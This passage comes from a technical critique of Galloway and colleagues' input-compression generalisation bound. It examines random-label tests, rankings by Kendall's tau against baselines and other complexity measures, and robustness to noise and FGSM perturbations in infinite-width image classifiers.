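The network was trained on the true labels with 20 values of λ between 0.0001 and 10, and the bound was calculated each time. It was then retrained on random labels with the same values of λ. On all five datasets, the values that gave a smaller bound on the true labels also made the network fit fewer of the random ones. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and EuroSAT, the network could lose much of its ability to fit random labels and still do well on the true ones. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, this difference between true and random labels was hard to see.

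Galloway and colleagues acknowledge a possible confound. λ is the only setting that changes here, and a larger λ both lowers the bound and directly limits how closely the network can fit any labels. Ranking the networks by 1/λ, without reference to information, would presumably give much the same correlation.

#### Changing only the labels

Keeping λ the same and changing only the labels avoids this problem. For EuroSAT the results were as follows, with all values except λ in percentages or percentage points:

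| λ | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Bound from lower estimate | Bound from upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | True | 97.9 | 98.7 | −0.8 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | Random | 71.3 | 50.0 | 21.3 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.01 | True | 99.5 | 98.6 | 0.9 | 33.7 | 60.2 |
| 0.01 | Random | 89.7 | 50.0 | 39.7 | 31.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.001 | True | 100.0 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 40.5 | 90.4 |
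| 0.001 | Random | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 197.6 |

With random labels, the gap exceeds the bound at λ = 0.1 (21.3 points against 15.5) and narrowly at λ = 0.01 (39.7 against 38.5), so the bound fails in both cases. Galloway and colleagues describe the bound as approximating the gap well in these cases, which is fair only for λ = 0.01.

They also argue that the bound need not hold exactly here, because random training labels and true test labels come from different distributions, but this difference does not explain the bound's failure. If the test labels were random too, both sets would come from the same distribution, and any classifier would still get about 50% of the test images right, so the gap would hardly change.

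The network trained on random labels has the smaller bound at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. At λ = 0.1, the bound is 33.1 points for the network trained on true labels, which classifies nearly all new images correctly, and 15.5 points for the one trained on random labels, which does no better than guessing. Subtracting the bound from training accuracy gives the lowest test accuracy the bound allows. At λ = 0.01, this minimum is 39.3% for true labels and 51.2% for random labels, even though the network trained on true labels is more accurate on new images.

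Galloway and colleagues attribute this to the difference in training accuracy. A network generally needs to keep more information to fit more of its training labels, and the network with random labels fitted far fewer. The formulas for infinite-width networks suggest how this works. The labels affect only the average output for each image, not the spread around it. When λ is large and the labels are random, the effects of neighbouring images' labels tend to cancel out, so the average probably stays close to zero. The outputs for different images then overlap more, so they contain less information about which image produced them.

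A fair comparison, on this view, requires equal training accuracy. Only the two networks with λ = 0.001 meet this condition, both at 100%, and the bound is higher for the random labels. However, the upper estimates of the information, 7.40 nats for the true labels and 8.96 for the random ones, both exceed the study's cut-off of 6.91 nats. Galloway and colleagues say the value for random labels should be discarded, but the same rule would also exclude the value for true labels. That leaves the lower estimates, which give bounds of 40.5 points for the true labels and 54.1 for the random ones. The bound for random labels is again higher, and it is close to the actual gap of 50 points, but a bound calculated from the lower estimate is no longer conservative.

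The random-label result at λ = 0.1 also shows that the derivation does not describe these networks. An upper estimate of 3.75 nats corresponds to about 43 clusters, or 23 to 24 training images in each. If the clusters were equal in size and fixed beforehand, the best possible strategy, giving each cluster its majority label, would get about 58% of the randomly labelled training images right on average. The network got 71.3%, so at least one of the derivation's assumptions must be wrong here. The obvious explanation is that training adapted the representation to these particular labels.

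#### Predicting where the bound will fail

More usefully, random labels can help identify the tasks on which the bound is unreliable. For each EuroSAT task in Experiment A, Galloway and colleagues recorded the bound at the point where increasing λ made the network fit the true labels at least ten points better than random ones. This difference appears while the bound is still high on easy tasks, but on hard tasks the network fits true and random labels about equally well until strong regularisation has lowered the bound.

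| EuroSAT task | Bound at which the labels differ | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 3 | 7.5% | 68% |
| 6 against 7 | 10.0% | 72% |
| 3 against 4 | 11.2% | 97% |
| 7 against 8 | 13.4% | 100% |
| 4 against 5 | 19.3% | 100% |
| 5 against 6 | 22.5% | 100% |
| 0 against 1 | 51.9% | 100% |
| 1 against 2 | 59.5% | 100% |
| 8 against 9 | 66.9% | 100% |

No pair of tasks is in the wrong order, and τ is 0.76 instead of 1 only because six tasks tie at 100%. The CIFAR-10 experiment used a difference of five points because the two kinds of label were harder to tell apart, and τ was 0.65.

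This check needs only the training set, so it could serve as a warning where no test data exist. But it has no cut-off yet that works across datasets, so someone with a new dataset would not know which value was high enough. Values between 10% and 12% corresponded to satisfaction rates of 72% and 97% on EuroSAT, but to rates from 35% to 79% on CIFAR-10, where the required difference was also smaller.

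### Ranking networks by their gaps

Galloway and colleagues also used Kendall's τ to check whether networks with higher bounds have larger gaps. They compared the bound with a simple baseline, training accuracy. Training accuracy is a strong baseline when test accuracy is about the same for all the networks on a task, as it was for EuroSAT classes 2 and 3, because the gap then depends almost entirely on training accuracy.

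For Experiment A, they calculated τ separately for each of the nine tasks, and also with the networks from all nine tasks pooled:

| Dataset | Training accuracy, average per task | Bound, average per task | Training accuracy, pooled | Bound, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.44 | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.33 |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
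| EuroSAT | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Within tasks, the baseline has the higher average on every dataset. Of the 45 individual tasks, the bound does better on three, the two tie on two, and the baseline does better on the other 40. In Experiment B, where each dataset has a fixed number of training examples, the median τ for the bound was positive on all five datasets but the baseline again had the higher median. (Galloway and colleagues left out the tasks on which τ was not statistically significant.)

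When the tasks were pooled, the bound did clearly better on MNIST and FashionMNIST. An invented example shows how pooling can hurt the training-accuracy baseline. On an easy task, two networks have training accuracies of 99% and 100% and gaps of 0 and 1 point. On a hard task, two others have accuracies of 95% and 97% and gaps of 4 and 6 points. Within each task, higher training accuracy goes with a larger gap, so τ is 1. The pooled τ is −0.33 because the easy task has both the higher accuracies and the smaller gaps. The bound can do better in such a case if it is higher for the hard task.

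Part of the bound's success in Experiment A may also come from the number of training examples, which varied from 250 to 2,000. The formula includes this number, and gaps generally shrink as the training set grows. Galloway and colleagues trained 750 ReLU networks to distinguish birds from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples. I(X;Z) alone ranked the gaps poorly across the three sizes, while the full bound made the results for different sizes consistent. They present this as an advantage of the bound, but it also means that a high τ across training sets of different sizes is not necessarily evidence for compression. A fairer baseline for Experiment A would combine training accuracy with the number of examples.

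The baseline cannot rank networks that all have 100% training accuracy, so Galloway and colleagues give it a τ of zero for this group. The bound's τ was 0.27 on MNIST, 0.39 on FashionMNIST, 0.32 on SVHN, 0.19 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on EuroSAT. If we ignore ties, the bound ordered about 60% to 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the best evidence that the bound contains information that training accuracy does not, although the number of training examples still varied within the group.

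Galloway and colleagues reply that poor ranking does not disqualify an upper bound. This is correct for a bound used only as a guarantee. The reply is less convincing here because they also recommend the bound for comparing models and searching for better architectures, and both uses depend on ranking.

The reply also depends on the bound holding, but it doesn't hold on the datasets where it ranks networks well. On MNIST every network satisfied the bound, but the pooled τ was 0.27. The gaps were at most a few percentage points, so there was little to rank, and some of the differences were noise from a test set of 2,000 images. On SVHN the pooled τ was 0.71, but more than half of the networks violated the bound. I(X;Z) and the number of examples together give a fair indication of which SVHN networks have larger gaps, but the formula that converts them to percentage points gives values that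 are too low.

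## Does the complexity of the data predict generalisation better than the complexity of the model?

Galloway and colleagues conclude that input compression measures complexity more effectively than a network's parameter count or depth. They call input compression data-centric and the other two model-centric. Parameter count has a poor record as a predictor of generalisation, but their study did not compare parameter count with the bound. I(X;Z), the measure of input compression, also depends on the network as well as the data.

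### What counts as complexity of the data

Some measures of data complexity describe only the inputs, such as their entropy or their intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to specify one input. Photographs of a cup turning on a table have an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many pixels they contain, because the angle determines everything else. Shuffling the labels changes neither measure, so neither can explain why a network generalises from true labels but not from random ones.

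Other measures describe how well the labels match a kernel, the function that determines which inputs a very wide network treats as similar. A task is simple in this sense if similar inputs usually have the same label. Different architectures have different kernels, so a task can be simple for one and complex for another.

I(X;Z) also depends on the trained network. For example, it usually falls as λ rises, even when the data stay the same. Galloway and colleagues write that the settings and length of training affect input compression at least as much as the architecture does.

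| Measure | Changes if the labels are shuffled | Changes with the architecture | Changes with λ or training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy or intrinsic dimension of the inputs | No | No | No |
| Match between labels and kernel | Yes | Yes | No |
| I(X;Z) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | No | Yes | No |

"Model complexity" is ambiguous too. The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what an architecture can express from the effective complexity of one trained model. The formula ax² + bx + c can express any quadratic curve, but with a = 0 it is only a straight line. Effective complexity depends on the training data, since the same network will usually learn a simpler function if a flat boundary separates the classes. I(X;Z) is more like effective complexity than like the entropy of a dataset.

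### The comparison that is missing

Galloway and colleagues use only training accuracy as a baseline. They could not have tested parameter count, because their infinitely wide networks all have infinitely many parameters. They could have tested depth, which they varied, but they do not report Kendall's τ between depth and the generalisation gap. They support the bound with their own evidence, but rely on other people's earlier work, on different networks and tasks, for the claim that depth, width and parameter count are weak predictors.

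### Ranking models on one dataset

A measure of the data alone has the same value for every model trained on that data, so all pairs of models are tied and Kendall's τ is zero. Most large studies of complexity measures have tested how well a measure ranks models trained on a single dataset, which only a measure that depends on the model can do.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 complexity measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Their main experiment used 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings, such as depth, width, learning rate and batch size, with three values per setting. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained over 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise predict the generalisation gap.

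They also tried to prevent a measure from scoring well for the wrong reason. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth, and at random when the depths were equal, would have a τ of 0.36 over all the networks. So they also calculated τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth measure would score only 0.11 on this average.

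| Measure | τ over all networks | Controlled average |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound (how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| A PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm (size of the weights along all routes through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
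| The true gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Sharpness here is high if small changes to the weights can raise the training error to 10%. It was the best predictor, and on the controlled average it even beat the true generalisation gap with noise added.

These results support Galloway and colleagues about parameter count, but parameter count is easy to outperform. The best measures in the table use the trained weights, which depend on the data, so they are not purely model-centric either. For networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, the input-compression bound had a τ of 0.19. That figure comes from infinite-width networks on several two-class tasks, so it is not directly comparable with those in the table, but it gives no reason to prefer the bound to sharpness.

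Parameter count is also informative when its τ is negative. When only depth changed, its τ was −0.91, so the network with more parameters had the smaller gap in about 95% of pairs. Predicting that deeper networks generalise better would therefore have ranked these networks very well, and a fair test of the bound against depth should include that prediction as a baseline.

#### The 2020 competition

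In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) invited other researchers to submit measures as code. Each measure took a trained network and its training set, and returned a number that was meant to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The organisers scored how much a measure's ordering of two networks revealed about the ordering of their gaps, given some of the training settings, so that a measure earned no credit for merely detecting a setting such as depth.

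Each task used one dataset, so a measure of the data alone would have scored zero. Parameter count would also have missed some differences in generalisation. The organisers report that two networks with the same architecture and regularisation, both with 100% training accuracy, could differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy because of the optimiser, learning rate or batch size. These networks have the same data, parameter count and kernel, so only a measure that depends on the outcome of training can distinguish them.

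Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma won with a measure that combines how well a hidden layer separates the classes and how well the network classifies blends of training images. Like I(X;Z), this measure depends on both the data and the trained network.

#### Doubts about the rankings

A measure can be right 90% of the time on average and still be wrong every time one particular setting is changed. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore judged measures by their worst case. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, repeated each comparison with different random seeds, and ignored differences in the generalisation gap that were small enough to be noise.

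In 1.6 million comparisons testing 24 measures, every measure had at least one change of setting for which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap. Most measures did well when only the number of training examples changed, although some bounds based on the size of the weights rose with more data. The effects of changing depth were much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth rose from three to four but failed completely from four to five, and nearly all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10, not SVHN. Width hardly affected the gap, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of different widths rose above the noise.

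The worst-case standard is strict, because a measure fails if it has even one bad case among thousands. It is better suited to judging a theory meant to explain generalisation than a tool for choosing between models, since a measure that is usually right can still help with that choice.

*Position* reports a more basic problem, which is that measures based on the size of the weights can change greatly when generalisation does not. In experiments with ResNet-50, an image classifier, on FashionMNIST, changing the optimiser from stochastic gradient descent to Adam lowered the path norm, one such measure, from about 10⁵ to about 10⁻¹. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the norm to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. Test error barely changed. *Position* also proves that in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers, one can make the weights grow enormously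 during training while the network computes the same function at every step. The generalisation gap stays the same, but any measure based on the size of the weights grows.

The input-compression bound has an advantage here because, for infinite-width networks, it depends on the distribution of outputs, so rescaling the weights without changing the outputs would not affect it. But stability alone does not make a measure a good predictor. *Position* also finds that measures based on parameter count are almost perfectly stable, because they do not depend on training.

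Within a single task, Galloway and colleagues' bound usually ranked networks less well than training accuracy did. When the bound does rank models on one dataset correctly, much of its success may come from λ, which strongly affects it, and not from any property of the data. Comparing the bound's ranking with a ranking by λ alone would show how much of that success is due to λ.

### Ranking datasets under one model

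If the network stays the same and the dataset changes, parameter count is constant, so it cannot predict differences in generalisation between the datasets. Any measure of the data that predicts these differences better than chance therefore predicts them better than parameter count does.

#### Measures of the inputs

Pope and colleagues found in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) that common image datasets have intrinsic dimensions far below their number of pixels, and that networks learn more easily from datasets with lower intrinsic dimensions. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, compared natural photographs with medical scans. Test error rose with intrinsic dimension in both, but much more steeply for the scans. They proposed that part of the reason is label sharpness, the largest ratio between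 the difference in two images' labels and the distance between the images. It is high when very similar images have different labels, as may happen when a tumour changes only a small part of a scan. Their result suggests that comparing datasets from different fields requires a measure that accounts for labels as well as intrinsic dimension.

Adding classes is a cruder way to vary the difficulty of a task. Konuk and Smith (2019), in *An empirical study of the relation between network architecture and complexity*, trained residual networks of various sizes on up to 3,761 classes of ImageNet pictures. Accuracy on held-out images fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of classes. Larger networks were more accurate at every number of classes, and their accuracy fell less steeply. The number of classes and the size of the network therefore both affected accuracy, and size mattered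 more on the harder tasks. The experiment measured accuracy, not the generalisation gap, and added classes in only one order. Guessing also succeeds less often when there are more classes, so part of the decline would occur even if the pictures were no harder to tell apart.

#### Labels and kernels

Arora, Du and colleagues derived a bound that uses the labels directly in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019). It covers very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient descent from small random weights until they fit the training set. Write y for the list of training labels, each +1 or −1, and n for their number. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss on new data is at most about

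√( 2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n )

plus a smaller term that shrinks as n grows. The training loss is close to zero, so this is also a bound on the gap. H is a table of kernel values between the training inputs. If all inputs have length 1 and θ is the angle between two of them in radians, their entry is

H = cos θ · (π − θ) / 2π

An input's entry with itself is 1/2. Take two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees. Their shared entry is 1/6, and inverting the table gives yᵀH⁻¹y = 3 if the labels are the same and 6 if they are opposite. The difference grows as the inputs move closer together:

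| Angle between the two inputs | yᵀH⁻¹y, same label | yᵀH⁻¹y, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 60° | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 30° | 2.3 | 14.4 |
| 10° | 2.1 | 57.2 |

Each row has the same inputs in both columns, so their entropy and intrinsic dimension don't change. Only the labels make one task harder. Two examples are far too few for a useful bound, since the square root is 1.73 even for the value of 3.

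This measure passes the random-label check. With random labels, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of the diagonal entries of H⁻¹, each of which is at least 2 because the diagonal entries of H are 1/2. For 1,000 examples the average is therefore at least 2,000, so the square root is about 2 or more and the bound is vacuous. A bound of 33 points would require yᵀH⁻¹y to be about 54. Arora, Du and colleagues report that their measure rose with the share of random labels and effectively determined the test error.

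They call it a complexity measure of data. Anyone can compute it without training a network, and it does not depend on the network's width. But H comes from a particular architecture, so the measure describes the data relative to that architecture.

The same example shows why some labellings are easier for a kernel than others. A kernel has basic patterns, called eigenvectors, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how much weight the kernel gives it. At 60 degrees the patterns are "same label", with eigenvalue 2/3, and "opposite labels", with eigenvalue 1/3. For each pattern, yᵀH⁻¹y is the squared length of y, which is 2, divided by the eigenvalue. This gives 3 for the same label and 6 for opposite labels. Labels that consist mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues are easy to learn from few examples.

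In a paper on spectral bias and task-model alignment, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) used this idea to derive a formula for the expected squared error on new data. Galloway and colleagues describe its predictions as in excellent agreement with the measured errors of infinite-width networks on MNIST and CIFAR as the number of examples varied. The formula also correctly predicts that telling 0 from 1 is easier than telling 8 from 9. It doesn't give a guaranteed limit on the error, but an accurate prediction is more useful for comparing tasks under one kernel.

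#### Random weights that fit the data

*Position* tests a related measure, based on the probability P that a network with random weights labels the whole training set correctly. This probability depends on the architecture and the labelled data, but not on training. It gives a PAC-Bayes bound if the prior is the distribution of random networks and Q is the same distribution restricted to those that fit the data. The divergence of Q from the prior is then ln(1/P). For classifiers with no training errors, leaving out terms that hardly matter when n is large, the average error ε satisfies

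−ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln(1/P) / n

Suppose a random network matches n random two-class labels with probability P = 2^(−n). The right-hand side is then ln 2, and the bound on the error is 50%, the same as the error from guessing. If the labels are simple enough that P is 2^(−n/10), the bound is 6.7%.

For ResNet-50, this bound was close to the actual errors and ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. A standard PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights had nearly the same value for all three. The two results are not fully comparable, because *Position* calculated the first bound on two-class versions of the datasets. Still, the weight-based measure did not reflect very large differences in difficulty, although it had ranked networks on one dataset fairly well in the 2019 study.

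The random-weight bound has the opposite weakness because, as *Position* acknowledges, it cannot detect the effects of the optimiser. In practice, researchers estimate P by treating the network as a Gaussian process, the distribution that describes infinitely wide networks before training. The bound may therefore reflect how well the Gaussian process generalises, which happens to be close to how well real networks generalise on these datasets. *Position* expects the bound to be less reliable where networks benefit from learning new features.

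#### Where I(X;Z) stands

The input-compression bound gives mixed results when the data change. It ranked networks trained on different MNIST and FashionMNIST tasks better than training accuracy did. But replacing the true EuroSAT labels with random ones sometimes lowered the bound, even though the generalisation gap rose sharply. On average, the bound based on yᵀH⁻¹y cannot be as far off in this way, because random labels always make it vacuous.

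Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that, for overparameterised networks, no bound computed from the training set and the network can be close to the true error for every data source. Suppose a network fits 1,000 images with two-class labels. All other images might follow the network's own rule, which makes its test error zero, or they might have random labels, which makes it about 50%. Both sources could have produced this training set, so the bound is the same for both. If it is high enough for the random source, it is far too high for the other. A measure of the data can therefore be accurate only where its assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a particular kernel suits natural images.

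### Leave-one-out error

For infinite-width networks, there is a simple rival that can rank both datasets and models. Leave-one-out error is the error a model makes on each training example when trained on all the others. It normally requires training n networks. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2021), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, use a formula that needs only one. If Θ is the table of kernel values between the training inputs, and Id is the identity matrix, the amount by which the prediction for example i misses its label is

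[ (Θ + λ Id)⁻¹ y ]ᵢ / [ (Θ + λ Id)⁻¹ ]ᵢᵢ

With λ = 0, a model trained on one of the two inputs at 60 degrees predicts a third of that input's label for the other. The leave-one-out error is therefore 0% if the labels are the same, because both predictions have the right sign, and 100% if they are opposite. The leave-one-out estimate depends on the labels, the kernel and λ.

Galloway and colleagues report that this estimate agreed very well with the test accuracy of a five-layer infinite-width network on MNIST and CIFAR with 500 to 2,000 training examples, nearly the same conditions as in their own study. They reply that they were not seeking the best bound for kernel regression, and that their bound needs only I(X;Z), which is defined for many other kinds of model. This reasonably defends the bound's wider scope, but its value outside kernel regression depends on measuring I(X;Z) there, which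 is still an unsolved problem for ordinary deterministic networks. A direct test within the study would take little work. Depth, λ, yᵀH⁻¹y with the right kernel for each architecture, and leave-one-out error could be calculated for the same networks and compared with the bound using Kendall's τ.

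## Does the bound track robustness better than test error does?

Galloway and colleagues conclude that the input-compression bound can help find failures of robust generalisation that standard measures of generalisation miss. Their evidence is one detailed example with satellite images and a set of rankings across thousands of infinite-width networks. Throughout, the robust gap is accuracy on clean training images minus accuracy on perturbed test images.

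### The EuroSAT example

The example is the task of telling pasture from sea or lake with 500 training images, on which the ordinary gap stayed below the bound throughout training. To measure robustness, Galloway and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a variance of 1/16 to the 2,000 test images. Once the accuracies had settled, the results for three values of the regularisation coefficient λ were:

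| λ | Bound | Gap on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 38 points |
| 0.5 | 23% | 19 points |
| 1.0 | 15% | 10 points |

At λ = 0.1 the network does badly on noisy images, but this is hard to tell from its accuracy on clean test images. Galloway and colleagues think a practitioner would probably have missed the problem. The bound of 50% is useless as a limit on the ordinary gap, but it is more than twice as high as the other two bounds and can be calculated without test images. Galloway and colleagues suggest stopping training earlier or raising λ, since either change lowers both the bound and the noisy gap.

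The noisy gap is smaller than the bound in all three rows. Galloway and colleagues call this a coincidence, because they chose the noise level arbitrarily. Very strong noise would reduce test accuracy to about 50%, so a network with nearly perfect training accuracy would have a gap of almost 50 points, far above the bounds of 23% and 15%. They consider it more important that the bound and the noisy gap fall together.

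They also caution that only λ and the training time varied. The three networks in the table differ only in λ, so ranking them by λ would predict the order of the noisy gaps perfectly without any measurement of information. The example shows that a larger λ lowers both quantities, but not that the amount of information in the representation affects robustness.

### Why information and sensitivity are linked

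The bound may be connected to robustness through I(X;Z). In an infinite-width ensemble, the output for an input x is normally distributed with mean μ(x) and variance Σ. I(X;Z) is large when the mean outputs for different images are far apart relative to the spread, √Σ, because the image can then be identified from the output. If similar images have very different mean outputs, the mean must change steeply between them, so a small change to an image may also change the output a lot.

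We can make this precise for a small change δ to the input. Let J be the gradient of the mean output with respect to the input, so that μ(x+δ) is approximately μ(x) + Jδ, and suppose that Σ is the same for both inputs. For any output z, the logarithm of the ratio between its two densities is

log [ p(z|x) / p(z|x+δ) ] = [ (z − μ(x) − Jδ)² − (z − μ(x))² ] / 2Σ

Now average this over outputs drawn for the original input x. The first square has an average of Σ + |Jδ|², and the second has an average of Σ, which leaves

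KL( p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x+δ) ) ≈ |Jδ|² / 2Σ

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs for the original and the altered input. Some invented values for a single input number and δ = 0.1 show how it behaves:

| Slope J | Spread √Σ | Shift in the mean output | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 nats |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 nats |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 nats |

A steeper slope or a narrower spread makes it easier to tell the altered input from the original. Either change also raises I(X;Z), which depends on how easily the outputs reveal the input.

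However, the last two rows have the same divergence but very different consequences for a classifier. Suppose the mean output for the original input is 0.6 and the decision boundary is at 0. A shift of 0.2 towards the boundary leaves the label unchanged, but a shift of 1.0 changes it. Information depends on the size of the shift relative to the ensemble's spread, whereas robust error depends on the size of the shift relative to the output's distance from the boundary.

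Regularisation can therefore lower the information without improving robustness. In the earlier case with one training example, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 multiplied the mean output for every input by two thirds, while the spread grew or stayed about the same, so the output revealed less about the input. But no mean output changed sign, so a classifier that uses the sign gave the same answers as before on clean, noisy and attacked inputs. *Position* argues that a generalisation measure should track the network's key invariances, meaning the changes that leave its behaviour the same. I(X;Z) does not track this invariance, since it falls while the classifier's answers stay the same.

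With more than one training example, λ also changes the shape of the function, which could make it more robust. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the kernel has an eigenvalue of 2/3 for "same label" and 1/3 for "opposite labels". Regularisation multiplies each pattern in the fitted outputs by its eigenvalue divided by the eigenvalue plus λ. At λ = 1/3, the network keeps 67% of what the two outputs have in common but only 50% of the difference between them. The output therefore varies less between similar inputs, relative to its overall size.

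A further limitation is that I(X;Z) depends only on the inputs that occur in the data. If a pixel is black in every image, a steep response by the network to that pixel adds nothing to I(X;Z), but noise or an attacker can still change the pixel.

Another option is to reduce local sensitivity directly. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a survey, describes a method that penalises the Fisher information of the extracted features with respect to the input. When the input is a single number and the output is normal with a fixed spread, the Fisher information is J²/Σ, so the divergence above is half the Fisher information times δ². This penalty limits sensitivity around each input, whereas penalising I(X;Z) limits how well the outputs distinguish inputs across the whole dataset.

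### Rankings across many networks

The most informative rankings come from the networks in Experiment A that fitted their training set perfectly. Their training error is zero, so the ordinary gap equals test error and the robust gap equals robust error. Kendall's τ between the bound and each kind of error was:

| Dataset | Clean test images | Gaussian noise | FGSM attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
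| FashionMNIST | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| EuroSAT | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

All the values are positive, so networks with higher bounds tend to have higher robust error, but the relationship is modest. If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.30 means the bound orders about 65% of pairs correctly, and a τ of 0.12 means about 56%. On SVHN, only 20 networks fitted the training set perfectly, and the correlations with noise and with the attack were not statistically significant.

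Training accuracy cannot rank the networks in this group. When Galloway and colleagues included the other networks, it ranked the robust gaps better than the bound did on every dataset. These are the average values of τ over the nine tasks:

| Dataset | Training accuracy, noise | Bound, noise | Training accuracy, attack | Bound, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
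| FashionMNIST | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| SVHN | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| EuroSAT | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The bound ranked the noisy gaps better on five of the 45 individual tasks and the attacked gaps better on six, with one tie in each case. In Experiment B, training accuracy also had the higher median τ for both noisy and attacked images.

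The bound did better when Galloway and colleagues pooled the tasks of the two easiest datasets. On MNIST its τ was 0.31 for noise and 0.24 for the attack, compared with 0.12 and 0.03 for training accuracy. On FashionMNIST its τ was 0.33 for noise and 0.31 for the attack, while the values for training accuracy were slightly negative. The two predictors tied at 0.65 for noise on CIFAR-10, and training accuracy was ahead in the other cases. The pattern was much the same for ordinary gaps.

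As with ordinary gaps, training accuracy has an advantage when the networks' test accuracies are about the same. If noise brings them to a similar level, training accuracy ranks the robust gaps almost perfectly, even though it contains no information about robustness. Ranking robust error itself would avoid this problem. Galloway and colleagues report rankings of gaps, so we have that comparison only for the networks with perfect training accuracy, where the gap equals the robust error.

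They report a strong monotonic relationship between the bound and the errors under noise and attack when only one setting changes, particularly when that setting is λ. This agrees with the EuroSAT example and has the same weakness, because ranking by λ alone would give the same order or its exact reverse.

#### How strong the attack was

The FGSM results come from a single quick attack. Galloway and colleagues consider it appropriate because infinitely wide networks behave as linear functions of their parameters. But a wide network with ReLU or Erf units is not linear in its *inputs*, so FGSM may miss the worst perturbation, and networks could rank differently under a stronger attack.

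If both use the same pixel scale, the noise is also much larger than the attack, typically 16 times as long on EuroSAT and 32 times as long on the other datasets. The two tests therefore measure rather different things, which may be why, on CIFAR-10, the bound has a τ of 0.20 with noise but only 0.12 with the attack.

### Which reading of the claim holds?

The claim could mean that the bound predicts robust error better than it predicts test error. For noise, it does so on all four datasets with usable results, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. For the attack, it predicts robust error better on MNIST and FashionMNIST, by 0.02 each, and worse on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, by 0.07 and 0.04. Galloway and colleagues do not report how uncertain these differences are.

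Even the small advantage for noise may not be specific to the bound. Training accuracy also ranked noisy gaps better than clean ones, with its average τ rising from 0.35 to 0.45 on MNIST and from 0.65 to 0.73 on EuroSAT. The bound's average rose by a similar amount on those two datasets but did not rise on SVHN or CIFAR-10. Both predictors probably improved on MNIST and EuroSAT because clean gaps on these easy tasks are too small to rank reliably. Noise makes the gaps larger, which would help almost any relevant predictor.

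The more useful reading is that the bound predicts robust error better than test error does, but Galloway and colleagues did not test this. They compared the bound only with training accuracy, and never ranked robust errors by clean test error. The EuroSAT example suggests that robustness can fall without clean accuracy showing it, but it covers only three values of λ on one task.

The published correlations cannot settle the question because they do not include the τ between test error and noisy error. On MNIST, the bound has a τ of 0.27 with test error and 0.30 with noisy error. If there are no ties, the bound orders about 36.5% of pairs differently from test error and 35% differently from noisy error. Test error and noisy error could then disagree on as few as 1.5% of pairs or as many as 71.5%, which corresponds to a τ anywhere between 0.97 and −0.43. The bound's τ of 0.30 lies well inside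 that range, so test error could track noisy error better or worse than the bound does. Galloway and colleagues measured both errors for every network, so the missing τ could be calculated without any new training.

A practitioner with a test set can add noise to it and measure the resulting error directly. The bound would be most useful to someone who has no spare data or doesn't know which perturbations to expect. For them, the relevant comparison is between the bound and quantities available from the training set, such as λ, training accuracy and accuracy on noisy training images. Galloway and colleagues did not try accuracy on noisy training images as a predictor.

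### Training finite networks to keep less information

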